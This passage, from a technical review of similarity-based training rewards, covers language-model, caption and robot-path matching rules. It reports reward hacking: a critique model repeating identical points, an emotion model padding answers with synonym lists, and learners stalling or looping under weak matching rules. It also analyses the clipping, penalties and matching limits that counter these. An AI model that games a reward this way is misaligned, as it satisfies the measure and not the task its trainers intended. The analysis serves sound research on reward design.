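| None (starting model) | 49.3 | 10.5 | 7.5 | 34.9 | 24.6 |
| Supervised, full reasoning | 26.8 | 3.9 | 5.4 | 20.2 | 16.6 |
| Supervised, final solutions | 36.2 | 5.1 | 3.8 | 31.6 | 16.3 |
| Reward for a correct final answer | 52.0 | 11.1 | 7.4 | 33.8 | 24.5 |
| Similarity of the whole solution | 51.8 | 11.7 | 6.9 | 34.9 | 25.9 |
| Similarity of each next step | 51.5 | 13.2 | 7.1 | 36.4 | 27.6 |
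| Next step, then correct final answer | 52.1 | 13.3 | 8.6 | 36.4 | 28.3 |

Supervised training on these solutions clearly harmed the model's performance, while the similarity reward did not. This is the firmest result in the table because the gap is around ten points and appears on every set of problems. A further round of training with a reward for correct answers did not repair the damage, and the supervised model then averaged only 17.4.

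The advantage of step-wise similarity over the other rewards is much smaller. Its size is also uncertain, because the seven scores listed for the step-wise model average 26.9, not the reported 27.6, although every other average in the table matches its scores. With the lower figure, the lead over whole-solution similarity is 1.0 point instead of 1.7. The single-answer results are also coarse, because AIME24 and AIME25 have 30 problems each. The step-wise model's lead of 3.3 points on each is one problem. Over 32 samples, it was ahead by 1.5 points on AIME24, almost level on AIME25 and slightly behind on AMC23.

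The comparison with whole-solution similarity comes closest to testing the effect of splitting the solution into steps. Both conditions use the same score and the same expert solutions, and neither lets reward accumulate, so avoiding loops can't explain the difference. But splitting the solution gives the learner more exercises from the same data, shows it correct earlier steps, and makes the feedback more precise. The experiment supports making these changes together but doesn't show which of them matters.

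Filtering mattered at least as much as splitting. When Deng and colleagues kept the exercises whose eight answers all earned nearly the same reward, the average was 24.7, about the same as the starting model's. Discarding those exercises raised the average to the reported 27.6. This is consistent with how group-relative training enlarges small differences in reward.

They also checked whether the model had just learned to write more, and found no significant difference in the length of its solutions before and after training. The check covers full solutions at test time, not the scored steps, but it gives no sign that padding caused the gains.

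For software, Deng and colleagues turned 5,000 successful attempts by Claude 3.7 Sonnet at fixing real programming issues into 134,000 exercises, about 27 per attempt. In each exercise, the learner, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, saw the expert's recent commands and their outputs, then wrote the next command. The trainer only had to compare this command with the expert's, not run it, which avoids the slow feedback that makes reinforcement learning on software difficult.

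On SWE-bench Verified, the trained model solved 14.8% of issues when it received the right files and 8.6% when it had to find them, more than twice the starting model's 5.8% and 3.2%. SWE-Gym-7B, which other researchers made from the same starting model with supervised training, solved 8.4% and 4.2%. This second comparison is weaker evidence about the training method, because the two models learned from different sets of expert attempts.

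### Why the reward does not accumulate

The matching score penalises repetition within a text but not across separately scored texts, so it does not by itself stop reward from accumulating. In the kitchen task, fifty separate copies of "go to fridge" would still earn a total reward of 50.

In the method of Wei and colleagues, the learner writes one patch per attempt and receives a reward of at most 1. The attempt then ends, so the learner can't make up for a poor patch by submitting it again. A longer patch has to match more of the reference to earn the same reward.

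Deng and colleagues make many comparisons, but the learner cannot control how many there are or what they contain. The expert's earlier steps determine which reference step is due, so repeating an old step no longer earns its old score. The learner's answer also does not affect which exercise comes next, so walking back to the fridge cannot bring back the exercise in which the fridge was the right answer. The four kitchen exercises can yield at most 4 in total, and the trainer never adds their rewards into one return. Each answer is compared only with other answers to the same exercise, so the training is not affected by the discount factor, the time limit or the bonus for success, on which the value of a loop depends.

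This arrangement also handles necessary repetition. If the expert has to place two objects and issues the same command twice, each occurrence is a separate exercise with its own history. The learner can earn the full reward both times, without a special rule to distinguish useful repeats from useless ones.

A step that makes no progress can still earn reward, but only once. "Go to fridge" earns 0.59 when the expert's step is to go to the microwave, because the two commands share a template. If the expert's step is "3x = 12, so x = 4", the wrong answer "3x = 12, so x = 5" scores 0.94, nearly the full reward. It ranks below any attempts in the group that give the exact answer, but if there are none, the attempt closest to the expert's wording ranks highest, whether or not it is right. Replacing string comparison with a better measure of meaning, such as a pair-scoring model, could reduce these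 errors without changing the structure that prevents loops.

### Mistakes the learner never has to live with

This protection also prevents the learner from training on the consequences of its own mistakes, because the expert's earlier steps replace whatever the learner did. If it writes "x = 5" in one exercise, the next exercise begins with the expert's "x = 4". If it leaves the fridge without the apple, the next exercise begins with the apple in hand. The learner therefore never practises noticing that it has gone wrong. Behaviour cloning has the same weakness.

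The problem grows with the length of the task. Suppose a learner takes an acceptable step 95% of the time while it is on the expert's path. Its chance of staying on the path for 27 steps, the average number of exercises per software attempt, is 0.95²⁷ ≈ 0.25. In the other three quarters of attempts, it reaches a situation its training did not cover. It may still recover using what it knew beforehand, but the reward has given it no practice at recovering.

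The published results only partly test how much a lack of practice in recovering from mistakes matters. In the mathematics tests, the model had to write whole solutions and build on its own earlier steps, and it still improved. In the software tests, it wrote patches inside a fixed procedure that first located the files and then prompted the model for a repair. It did not have to work through dozens of its own commands and their outputs, where the lack of practice would matter most.

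R³, another method in the same mathematics experiments, keeps the expert's opening steps but doesn't reward similarity. At first, the learner starts near the end of the expert's solution, finishes the problem alone and earns a reward if the final answer is correct. Later exercises start earlier in the solution. From each starting point, the learner faces the results of its own steps. Deng and colleagues report an average of 26.6 for their version of R³, compared with 27.6 for step-wise similarity (26.9 when calculated from the listed scores). This gap is too small to establish that scoring each step is better than letting the learner finish.

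The best result in the table came from using the two kinds of training in sequence. The model first learned from step-wise similarity, then wrote whole solutions for a reward based on the final answer. Only the second stage exposes the model to its own errors, and that stage depends on the model succeeding at least occasionally. On a smaller, three-billion-parameter model, the same sequence averaged 19.5, compared with 17.7 for the final-answer reward alone and 16.4 before training.

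The second stage needs a final answer that the trainer can check. Without one, a trainer who wants the learner to practise recovering from mistakes has to score similarity over the learner's own attempts. The expert's earlier steps then no longer determine which reference step to compare with next, so the reward rule has to select it based on what the learner has done.

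## Repetition and padding in text-overlap rewards

Even if the trainer compares each answer with the reference only once, the learner still controls what the answer contains and can repeat text within it. The *difflib* score falls when an answer includes a second copy of the reference, but many other text-overlap scores do not. Whether repetition raises the reward depends on how the score treats multiple words or points that match the same part of the reference.

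### Clipping and the brevity penalty

Papineni, Roukos and colleagues dealt with this problem in machine translation in *Bleu* (2002), which introduced a score that compares a machine's translation with one or more human reference translations. The score starts from precision, the share of the machine's n-grams (runs of n consecutive words) that also occur in a reference.

Suppose the reference is "The cat is on the mat" and the machine writes "the" seven times. Every word it wrote occurs in the reference, so its precision on single words is 7/7. BLEU avoids this by clipping, which counts an n-gram at most as many times as it occurs in the reference. "The" occurs twice in the reference, so the precision falls to 2/7. With several references, the cap is the highest count in any one of them.

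Clipping does nothing about answers that are too short. "The cat" has a precision of 2/2, though it leaves out most of the sentence. BLEU therefore multiplies precision by a brevity penalty,

BP = 1 if c > r, and exp(1 − r/c) if c ≤ r,

where c is the length of the answer and r the length of the reference. For "the cat" the penalty is exp(1 − 6/2) ≈ 0.14. Papineni (2002), in another account of the score, describes its purpose as preventing cheating. The full score is usually

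BLEU = BP × (p₁p₂p₃p₄)^(1/4),

where pₙ is the clipped precision for runs of n words.

Repetition lowers the score under this formula. If the machine writes the whole reference twice, the four precisions are 6/12, 5/11, 4/10 and 3/9, and the score drops from 1 to 0.42.

However, the brevity penalty can reward padding. If m single words match, the single-word score of a short answer is (m/c) × exp(1 − r/c), which rises with c until the answer is as long as the reference. Adding four unrelated words to "the cat" raises its score from 0.14 to 0.33. The effect is nearly as strong when the score uses all four run lengths. A 50-word answer to a 100-word reference then scores about a third higher if it adds 50 words that match nothing. Past the length of the reference, every unmatched word lowers the score, so padding helps only up to that length.

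Image captioning went through a similar correction. *CIDEr* (2014) proposed a score that compares a caption with several human captions and gives more weight to n-grams that are rare across all images. The basic version sometimes gave a higher score to a long caption that repeated heavily weighted words. The paper therefore also proposed a sturdier version, CIDEr-D, which multiplies the score by

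exp(−d² / 2σ²),

where d is the difference in length between the two captions and σ sets the tolerance. A length penalty alone would have left a loophole, since a caption could repeat a strong phrase until it reached the right length. CIDEr-D therefore clips the counts as well. It also stops treating different forms of a word as the same word. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.94 with those of the original, so the protections changed the ranking only slightly. *Microsoft COCO Captions* (2015) adopted CIDEr-D for a public evaluation server because it was harder to game.

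The length penalty created a new problem because it ignores the reference's length. With σ = 6, a caption six words too long loses 39% of its score whether the reference has 10 words or 60. *CIDEr-R* (2021) replaces 2σ² with the square of the reference's length, so the loss is 30% for the 10-word reference and 1% for the 60-word one. It also adds a separate penalty for repetition, because a looser length penalty leaves more room for repeated words.

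### What precision, recall and F1 reward

The same trade-offs appear when a scorer compares points or labels instead of words. Suppose the reference contains n points, and the learner makes g points, of which h match. Then

precision = h/g, recall = h/n, and F1 = 2h/(g + n).

Three answers to a reference with four points show how the measures differ:

| Answer | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
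| One safe point, which matches | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Four points, three of which match | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Twenty points, four of which match | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.33 |

Recall never falls when the learner adds text, so a learner rewarded for recall should write as much as it can. Rewarding each rise in recall as it happens does not change this, since the rises add up to the final recall. A learner rewarded for precision should make one point it is sure of and stop. F1 penalises both extremes, but with F1, as with the *difflib* ratio, the learner still gains on average by adding a guess whose chance of matching is greater than half the current score.

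This reasoning assumes that each point is new, and F1 discourages length only if the scorer handles duplicates properly. In the earlier example, where a critique states its one matching point nine times, crediting every copy raised F1 from 0.5 to 0.64. If the scorer deletes the copies before counting, F1 stays at 0.5 and the repetition isn't penalized. If it counts the copies as unmatched points, as BLEU does with surplus words, F1 drops to 0.17.

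### Critiques that repeat themselves

The model in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* reads two chatbot responses, critiques them in writing and picks the better one. A pick can be right by luck, and even strong models gave flawed critiques in 20–30% of the cases where they picked correctly, so the researchers rewarded the critique as well as the pick.

The researchers chose the similarity measure with a small test. They labelled 49 critiques by hand as correct or not, then had a language model extract the arguments from each critique and its human counterpart and compare them. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the scorer and all arguments counted, recall classified 46 of the 49 critiques correctly, F1 classified 42 and precision 39. Recall did best, but using it later led to too many critiques. This problem could not have appeared in the test because no one had yet trained a model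 to raise its recall.

The researchers settled on F1, computed over the main arguments only, with the cheaper GPT-5 mini as the scorer. A wrong pick earned 0 and a right pick earned 1, plus a fixed bonus of at most 1 if F1 exceeded 0.5. The fixed bonus limits how much similarity can earn, but a little repetition may be enough to get it. A critique with one matching point and one wrong one has an F1 of exactly 0.5 and gets no bonus. If it repeats the matching point once and the scorer credits the copy, its F1 rises to 0.57 and it gets the full bonus.

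The model began to repeat identical critiques only late in a longer training run. By then a second model was predicting the reward for examples that had no human critique, so the model may have been exploiting the scorer, the predictor or both. The researchers changed the scorer's instructions. This also affects the predictor, which learns from the scorer's results. The scorer now first checks whether a critique makes the same point several times and, if so, sets the similarity to zero. Otherwise, each argument can match only once. This is harsher than clipping, because one repeated point removes the credit for all the others.

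The researchers published no repetition rates from before and after the change, so its effect is unknown. They did measure whether the similarity reward helps overall. A seven-billion-parameter model averaged 63.4% over seven benchmarks with it and 61.6% with a reward for correct picks alone. The 63.4% is calculated from the seven listed scores; the paper prints the average as 64.8%. The critiques used 4,436 different adjectives and verbs with the similarity reward and 1,633 without it. That is some evidence against a collapse into stock phrases, although longer critiques would also contain more different words.

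The researchers also tried giving the similarity bonus for wrong picks, and the average fell to 62.8%. That version's similarity score stagnated or declined late in training. Requiring a correct pick is therefore probably a useful safeguard, but it does not prevent repetition in attempts with a correct pick.

### Lists of emotion words

In *AffectGPT-RL*, Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to name the emotions of a person in a video clip, without a fixed list of labels. The reward was an F1 score designed to be fair to different wordings. The scorer reduces each word to a base form, so that "happiness" becomes "happy", and merges synonyms such as "happy" and "joyful". It then replaces each word with a broader category from an emotion wheel, a chart that groups specific emotions under general ones. It compares the categories from the model's answer with those from the reference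 answer, and averages the F1 over five wheels.

Since a set has no duplicates, "happy, joyful, cheerful" can get the same reward as "happy". The model learned to give long lists of emotion words. Lian and colleagues explain that synonyms don't lower the reward, while each additional word is another chance to match. Using five wheels may add to the effect, because two similar words can share a category on one wheel but not on another, which makes a near-synonym a low-risk way to hedge.

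To discourage the lists, they multiplied the reward by a penalty whenever the answer had more words than the reference. The penalty counts every word, so synonyms are no longer free. They tried three formulas, where a is the number of words in the answer and y the number in the reference:

| Penalty | Factor when a > y | Example: y = 4, a = 8 | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 1/(a − y + 1) | 0.20 | 67.74 |
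| Proportional | y/a | 0.50 | 68.05 |
| Logarithmic | log y / log a | 0.67 | 68.00 |
| None | 1 | 1.00 | 68.39 |

The scores with a penalty are averages of three runs, while the score without one comes from a single run. Lian and colleagues report that all three penalties stopped the overlong answers, but they record this only as yes or no, without giving lengths. The strict penalty also made the reward deteriorate during training, so they recommend the other two. The penalties' test scores differ too little to justify choosing one over another.

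The model scored 62.52 after supervised training on 31,327 clips, before reinforcement learning on 1,000 more. Supervised training on both sets reached only 62.84, so the extra data does not explain the gain from reinforcement learning. Padding does not explain most of it either. The test used the same F1 score without any penalty, so long lists could still have earned extra points there. Yet adding penalties to the reward lowered the test score by less than a point, out of a gain of nearly six, so the model had become better at the task even though it had also exploited a flaw in the reward.

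The logarithmic formula was meant to be the most lenient, but it is the harshest when the reference contains one word, because log y is then zero and any answer of two or more words gets no reward. Some over-production also remained despite the penalties. On four benchmarks that only require classifying a speaker as positive or negative, the trained model scored between 0.2 and 1.9 points lower than before reinforcement learning. Lian and colleagues attribute this partly to its tendency to add finer emotion words where a simple label would do.

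In an earlier version of the work, *AffectGPT-R1* (2025), Lian, Zhang and colleagues reported that rewarding the model only for similarity between the emotions in its reasoning and those in its answer lowered the test score from 62.52 to 57.55. A similarity reward needs a reference that the model cannot change. Here the model writes both texts, so it can make them agree without describing the clip correctly.

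### BLEU as a reward for open-ended answers

Earlier attempts to train translation systems on BLEU led to unstable training and poor output. In *BLEUBERI*, Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) tried again with modern language models and general instructions, such as requests for advice or a piece of writing. They first checked BLEU against human preferences between pairs of chatbot answers. BLEU with five references matched the human preference 74.2% of the time, compared with about 77% for two trained reward models and 65.1% for always choosing the longer answer. Neither clipped precision nor the brevity penalty alone agreed closely with human preferences.

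They then trained three models on the 5,000 instructions where the untrained models had scored lowest. The reward for each answer was its BLEU score against a single reference. For comparison, they also trained the same models either with a reward model or by supervised fine-tuning on the references. The figures are averages over four benchmarks, judged by another language model.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
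|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| Supervised, one pass | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| Supervised, 1,250 steps | 45.8 | 37.7 | 32.1 |
| Reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
| BLEU | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |

BLEU worked as a reward. A random reward brought the larger Qwen model only to 35.3 and lowered the smaller one to 25.8, so the gains from BLEU did not come from reinforcement learning alone. However, plain imitation through supervised training for the same number of steps did better than BLEU on both Qwen models and about as well on Llama.

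Two of Chang's co-authors also compared 120 pairs of answers without knowing which model had written each one. They judged the BLEU-trained model's answer at least as good as the other in 67.5% and 52.5% of cases. These figures include ties, so they support rough equality at most.

The BLEU-trained models showed no sign of runaway repetition. Chang and colleagues measured how often each answer reused phrases of one to four words. In the order of the table, the rates were 15.5%, 19.5% and 18.9% with BLEU; 13.2%, 15.9% and 16.0% with the reward model; and 20.1%, 22.6% and 17.4% with one pass of supervised training. BLEU produced somewhat more repetition than the reward model in all three cases, but less than supervised training in two. Longer answers naturally reuse more phrases, which accounts for some of the difference on the Qwen models but not on Llama, where the BLEU-trained model wrote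 the shortest answers.

Clipping is a likely reason for this result, since BLEU penalizes surplus copies and the critique scorer apparently rewarded them. But the experiment also gave repetition little chance to develop. The models saw each of the 5,000 instructions only once, and training limited answers to 512 tokens. The critique model had 164,000 training examples and began repeating itself only late in training. BLEU might show similar problems under longer training.

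The results depended a good deal on which model wrote the references. In a smaller experiment with 1,000 instructions, the larger Qwen model averaged 42.4 with references by Claude 3.7 Sonnet but only 34.6, about its starting level, with references by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini's references averaged 670 tokens, more than the learner could write in training. The brevity penalty would then reward filler right up to the learner's length limit, which may partly explain the lower score. BLEU also agrees less with people when references are long, and Chang and colleagues suggest this is because the many unmatched phrases obscure the useful differences.

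The trained models did pick up a stock phrase. After training on BLEU, the smaller Qwen model began 51.6% of its answers with "Certainly!" and the larger one 27.1%. Fewer than 1% of the references contain the word, so it could hardly have raised the score. After training with the reward model, the smaller model began 70.6% of its answers with "Sure!" and the larger one 35.2%. Chang and colleagues think that training amplified a slight existing tendency, much as *RAGEN* proposed for the Echo Trap. A model's repeated use of a phrase therefore doesn't prove that the phrase raises the reward.

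Repetition also occurs with rewards other than overlap scores. In *Gazal-R1* (2025), a medical model rewarded for length lengthened its answers by repeating phrases, and the researchers added a penalty for repeated three-word sequences. In *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), training a story-writing model against a list of quality criteria raised its repetition score from 11.51 to 13.58. A version that compared answers in pairs and ordered the criteria into a curriculum lowered the score to 7.52.

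### Similarity of meaning

A reward based on embeddings can credit a paraphrase that shares few words with the reference. Chang and colleagues also trained the larger Qwen model with BERTScore, which turns every token of both texts into an embedding that reflects its context. With 1,000 instructions and five references for each, the models trained with BERTScore and with BLEU both averaged 44.2. The model trained with a combination of BLEU and ROUGE-L, a score that puts more weight on recall, averaged 41.6. The result suggests that embedding similarity can serve as a reward for open-ended text, but they give no repetition rates for these models.

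BERTScore's formula can fail to penalize repetition. To compute precision, it compares each of the learner's tokens with the closest token in the reference and averages the results. This is the best-match rule from the kitchen example, averaged over tokens instead of summed over steps. Any number of the learner's tokens can match the same reference token, so there is no equivalent of clipping. Recall compares each reference token with the learner's closest one, so seven copies of "the" would still lack close matches for "cat" and "mat". But if an answer already covers the reference, with every token matching at about 0.9, a second copy would match about as well, apart from small changes due to context, and the score would stay near 0.9. Under BLEU, writing a perfect answer twice cuts the score by more than half.

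## Matching a whole path: nearest states, optimal transport and time warping

Robot learning uses the same best-match idea, with positions or camera images in place of words. The reference is a demonstrated path, often a list of video frames, and the trainer scores each frame of the learner's path by its distance from the demonstration. Since both paths can contain hundreds of frames, the trainer needs a rule for pairing the frames.

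Suppose a robot arm has to press four buttons in the order A, B, C, D. The buttons are at the corners of a square, and the distance between two buttons is the number of sides between them, so it is 1 for neighbours and 2 for opposite corners. The demonstration has one frame at each button, and three learners take four frames each:

- the first finishes the task: A B C D;
- the second stalls: A B B B;
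- the third goes round in reverse: A D C B.

The reversing learner is based on a counterexample in *Imitation Learning from a Single Temporally Misaligned Video* (Huey, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which tested several of these rules before proposing a new one, ORCA. All the rewards in this example are negative distances, so the best possible total is 0, and a learner's loss is the total distance the rule assigns to it.

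### Nearest state

The simplest rule compares each of the learner's frames with the closest frame anywhere in the demonstration:

rₜ = −minⱼ d(xₜ, yⱼ),

where xₜ is the learner's frame at time t, yⱼ is frame j of the reference and d is the distance between them. All three learners have a loss of 0, because every frame they produce coincides with some frame of the demonstration. A learner that never leaves A also has a loss of 0.

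A learner that moves may score worse than one that stays still. As it moves, it passes through positions that match the demonstration imperfectly, and each one adds to the total distance. The starting position usually matches the first reference frame almost exactly, and the rule lets the learner repeat that match any number of times. If the trainer converts the distances into positive scores, the loop arithmetic from the kitchen example applies here too.

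### Optimal transport

Optimal transport limits repeated matches by giving each reference frame a fixed capacity. Each of the learner's T frames carries a weight of 1/T, and each of the reference's m frames has room for a weight of 1/m. The trainer looks for the cheapest way to move all the weight into the available room. If μ(t, j) is the weight that goes from the learner's frame t to reference frame j, the trainer minimises

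Σₜ Σⱼ μ(t, j) d(xₜ, yⱼ), subject to Σⱼ μ(t, j) = 1/T and Σₜ μ(t, j) = 1/m.

With μ* as the cheapest plan, the reward for frame t is

rₜ = −Σⱼ μ*(t, j) d(xₜ, yⱼ).

The stalling learner has three frames at B, but only one can be matched to B. The other two must be matched to C and D, at distances of 1 and 2. The loss is therefore 3/4, or 3 after multiplying by the number of frames, which puts it on the same scale as the other rules. Stalling for longer doesn't help, because the rewards add up to minus the average distance, whatever the length of the run.

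The reversing learner still has a loss of 0, because it visited the right buttons and the formula ignores when it visited them. *Robot Policy Learning with Temporal Optimal Transport Reward* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives a shorter example. A demonstrator waits in one state and then moves to another, while a learner moves to the second state and then goes back. The two paths contain the same frames, so the learner receives a perfect score even though it ends where it began.

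They also point out that the reward for a step depends on what the learner does later. The finishing learner loses nothing when it arrives at B. The stalling learner makes the same correct move, but its three frames at B are identical, and the usual solver spreads weight evenly where it can. Each frame therefore loses about 1, including the first.

### Time warping

Dynamic time warping, a method from speech recognition, preserves order while allowing the two paths to run at different speeds. It pairs the first frame of one path with the first of the other, and the last with the last. In between, each new pair must advance by one frame in the learner's path, in the reference, or in both. Out of all such pairings, the trainer chooses the one with the lowest total distance. If D(t, j) is the lowest total for the learner's first t frames and the reference's first j, then

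D(t, j) = d(xₜ, yⱼ) + min{D(t−1, j), D(t, j−1), D(t−1, j−1)}.

The reversing learner now has a loss of 4 because the pairing can't go backwards. The stalling learner has a loss of 3 because the pairing must still match a frame at B with C and the learner's last frame with D.

However, any number of the learner's frames can share one reference frame, so waiting does not increase the loss. A learner that spends a thousand frames at B before pressing C and D has a loss of 0. If it never leaves B, its loss is 3, however long it stays.

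A learner that finishes may even receive a larger penalty than one that doesn't. Suppose that crossing each side of the square takes six steps. The five frames between two buttons are 1/6, 2/6, 3/6, 2/6 and 1/6 of a side from the nearest button, so each crossing adds 1.5 to the penalty and the complete run totals 4.5. A learner that crosses to B and stays there also totals 4.5, with 1.5 for the crossing and 3 at the end. One that never leaves A totals only 4. Huey and colleagues describe a similar tie in a grid world, between a path that gets stuck at the second stage and one that completes the task.

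A demonstration with more frames would break the tie, because the moving learner would then match it closely all the way. But most of the penalty for not finishing would still fall on the learner's last frame. With γ = 0.9, which Huey and colleagues used for their robot-arm tasks, a penalty sixty steps ahead is discounted to 0.2% of its size.

### Assuming an equal pace

Fu and colleagues went back to transport and added a window. Their rule, TemporalOT, allows weight to move from the learner's frame t to reference frame j only if

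|t − j| ≤ k.

With k = 1, the reversing learner's loss rises from 0 to 4, while the stalling learner's stays at 3. The matching still ignores order within the window, so a wide window brings back the original fault. TemporalOT also replaces the distance between two frames with the average distance between corresponding frames in short runs starting at each, so the direction of movement affects the result.

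Dong and colleagues proposed a simpler rule, segment matching, which doesn't require solving a transport problem. The trainer cuts the reference into as many consecutive segments as the learner has frames, as evenly as possible, and compares frame t only with segment Γₜ:

rₜ = −min d(xₜ, y) over all y in Γₜ.

If the two paths have the same length, each segment is a single frame. The stalling learner then has a loss of 3 and the reversing learner a loss of 4.

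Both rules assume the learner moves at about the same pace as the demonstrator. Suppose the demonstrator hesitated at the start, so the recording is A A A B C D. One learner finishes promptly and rests at the last button, giving A B C D D D. Another copies the hesitation and then stops at B, giving A A A B B B. The table gives the losses for these two learners and for the earlier pair, with a window of k = 1 for TemporalOT.

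| Rule | Stalls (A B B B) | Reverses (A D C B) | Finishes promptly (A B C D D D) | Hesitates, then stops (A A A B B B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest state | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Optimal transport | 3 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Time warping | 3 | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| TemporalOT | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Segment matching | 3 | 4 | 6 | 3 |

TemporalOT and segment matching give a higher reward to the learner that stops at B than to the one that completes the task. Optimal transport ranks them correctly, but it still penalizes the prompt learner for spending more time at D than the demonstrator did.

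### Spending each expert state

With optimal transport and time warping, the trainer can't score any step until the episode is over. *Primal Wasserstein Imitation Learning* (Dadashi, Hussenot and colleagues, 2020) avoids this by matching greedily. At the start of each episode, every state in the demonstration has the same weight. As the learner acts, the trainer matches each step with the closest demonstration state that still has weight left and deducts the weight it uses. Once a state's weight is used up, the state can't be matched again for the rest of the episode.

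The reward is positive and falls exponentially with distance. In the button example, suppose a step at distance d earns 5e⁻ᵈ. The stalling learner earns 5 at A and 5 on its first frame at B. B is then used up, so the next frame must match C and earns 1.8, and the last must match D and earns 0.7. Its total is 12.5, compared with 20 for finishing the task. Later frames can't reduce the reward for first reaching B, as they can under ordinary transport. The reversing learner also earns 20, because the rule still ignores order.

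Greedy matching can use up an expert state that a later step would have matched better. In one three-step example, the greedy total distance is 7 when the best possible is 5. In the reported experiments, however, the greedy total stayed close to the true transport distance.

Dadashi and colleagues tested the method on six simulated robots. Given one demonstration with only every twentieth step kept, the humanoid averaged a score of over 7,000, which means it ran. Earlier work had counted the task as solved at 5,000, a score the humanoid can reach by standing.

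They also ran a version in which each expert state can be matched any number of times, which turns the method into a nearest-state reward. Performance dropped significantly on Ant, Walker and HalfCheetah. Since the distance measure and the training algorithm were the same, the drop is good evidence that limiting repeated matches helps. They call the limit indispensable for recovering the expert's behaviour, but a result on half the robots doesn't support a claim that strong.

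In another test, a simulated hand learned to open a door consistently from 25 human demonstrations, using only the video. The reward was positive and the episode ended when the door opened. The arm in Kostrikov and colleagues' experiments had failed to learn under the same combination. The difference may arise because a learner that waits uses up the nearby expert states and so earns less and less reward, but the door task was not tested without this limit on reusing expert states.

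### Following a timetable

The strictest rule compares the learner at time t only with the demonstrator at time t. DeepMimic, a 2018 method for teaching simulated characters to move, used this rule. Dadashi and colleagues criticised its matching by time as hard to use when the starting position varies.

The approach is still in use for driving, where timing is part of the task. Canevaro, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *DriveMLP*, trained a small neural network to drive in a simulator that replays recorded traffic. The other cars follow their recorded paths regardless of what the learner does, so the human driver's position at each moment remains a sensible target. The reward is

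rₜ = 0.7 exp(−δₜ / 3κₜ) + 0.3 exp(−|vₜ − vₜ*| / 4),

where δₜ is the distance between the learner's car and the human's, κₜ is how far the human moved in the last step, and vₜ and vₜ* are the two speeds in metres per second. A small constant, left out here, prevents division by zero when the human is stationary.

Suppose the human drives at a steady 10 metres per second and the learner stops instantly. The learner falls behind by one κ per step, so its reward is 0.53 after one step, 0.28 after three and 0.05 after ten. The reward then levels off at about 0.025, compared with 1 for keeping up. Under a nearest-state rule for position, the stopped car would keep its full position score indefinitely, because the human once passed through that spot.

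The trainer also ends the episode, with a penalty of 1, if the car leaves the road, hits something or drives at more than twice the human's speed. Since the other rewards are never negative, the car has no incentive to crash early. The speed rule doesn't end the episode when the car stops, but the timetable discourages stalling.

Canevaro and colleagues tested the result on nuPlan, a planning benchmark drawn from more than 1,500 hours of human driving. When the surrounding cars reacted to the learner, it scored 86.5 out of 100. The same network scored 32.4 with behaviour cloning and 58.7 with an adversarial reward. The reward doesn't account for all of the 86.5, because ending episodes early also raised the score. It fell to 78.7 without the off-road rule, 79.1 without the collision rule and 84.1 without the speed rule.

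The rules compare as follows:

| Rule | Limits repeated matches | Enforces order | Tolerates a different pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest state | No | No | Yes |
| Optimal transport | Yes | No | Partly |
| Primal Wasserstein | Yes | No | Partly |
| Time warping | No | Yes | Yes |
| TemporalOT | Yes | Only beyond the window | Only within the window |
| Segment matching | Yes | Yes | No |
| Timetable tracking | Yes | Yes | No |

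### Results on robot-arm tasks

Researchers have compared several of these rules on Meta-World, a benchmark of simulated tasks for a robot arm at a table, such as opening a door, pressing a button or lifting a ball above a basketball rim. Episodes last a fixed 125 or 175 steps, so the learner can't gain or lose by ending one early.

Fu and colleagues trained the arm on nine of these tasks with two video demonstrations each. A run counted as successful if the task was solved at its last step. TemporalOT succeeded in 61.1% of test runs on average, compared with 35.5% for ordinary transport and 2.5% for behaviour cloning. Removing either the window or the averaging over neighbouring frames made the results worse.

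A sparse reward for success averaged only 20.8% across nine tasks. On seven of them it reached 14% at most, because the arm hardly ever succeeded by chance. On the other two, locking a door and opening a window, it reached about 86%, while TemporalOT reached 33% and 55%. Rewarding success may work much better than matching a path when the learner can find success without help.

The experiments also confirm that TemporalOT is sensitive to pace. On the basketball task, speeding up the demonstration two, three and four times lowered its success rate from 94.4% to 91.8%, 77.2% and 43.8%. Huey and colleagues used a harsher, uneven change, leaving the first fifth of each demonstration at normal speed and accelerating the rest by five to ten times. They measured the share of time the arm spent in a successful state, divided by the expert's share. Over ten tasks, TemporalOT averaged 0.11, optimal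 transport 0.04 and time warping 0.01. Time warping did worst even though it is designed for differences in pace, which suggests that letting the arm wait without penalty is a serious fault in practice.

Some failures would occur under any pairing rule. In one task, the arm must put a brown block into a hole in a table of nearly the same colour. Fu and colleagues found that the arm copied the demonstrated movement and ended in the right place, but without the block. The network that turned images into numbers probably did not capture the block, so the distance between a frame with it and a frame without it was small.

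### Fixed datasets and exploration

Dong and colleagues made the broadest comparison, testing four rules on 32 benchmarks. Nine were the Meta-World tasks, where the learner explored for itself with two demonstrations per task. The other 23 were offline: the learner trained on a fixed dataset of earlier runs and could not try anything new. For each dataset, they used the best run as the demonstration and replaced the original rewards with similarity rewards.

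The Meta-World column below adds up the success rates on the nine tasks, so the maximum is 900. The other columns add up normalised scores for nine datasets of running robots, eight of a robotic hand and six of a four-legged robot in a maze. A normalised score of 100 is roughly expert level.

| Reward | Meta-World (online) | Running (offline) | Hand (offline) | Maze (offline) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
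| Nearest state | 0 | 679 | 129 | 404 |
| Optimal transport | 392 | 662 | 137 | 385 |
| Segment matching | 413 | 709 | 134 | 384 |
| Segment matching, smoothed | 440 | – | – | – |
| TemporalOT | 450 | 695 | 140 | 383 |
| True task reward | 188 | 709 | 148 | 390 |

Agents trained with the nearest-state reward solved none of the Meta-World tasks. Offline, the reward was competitive everywhere, and in the maze it worked better than the true task reward.

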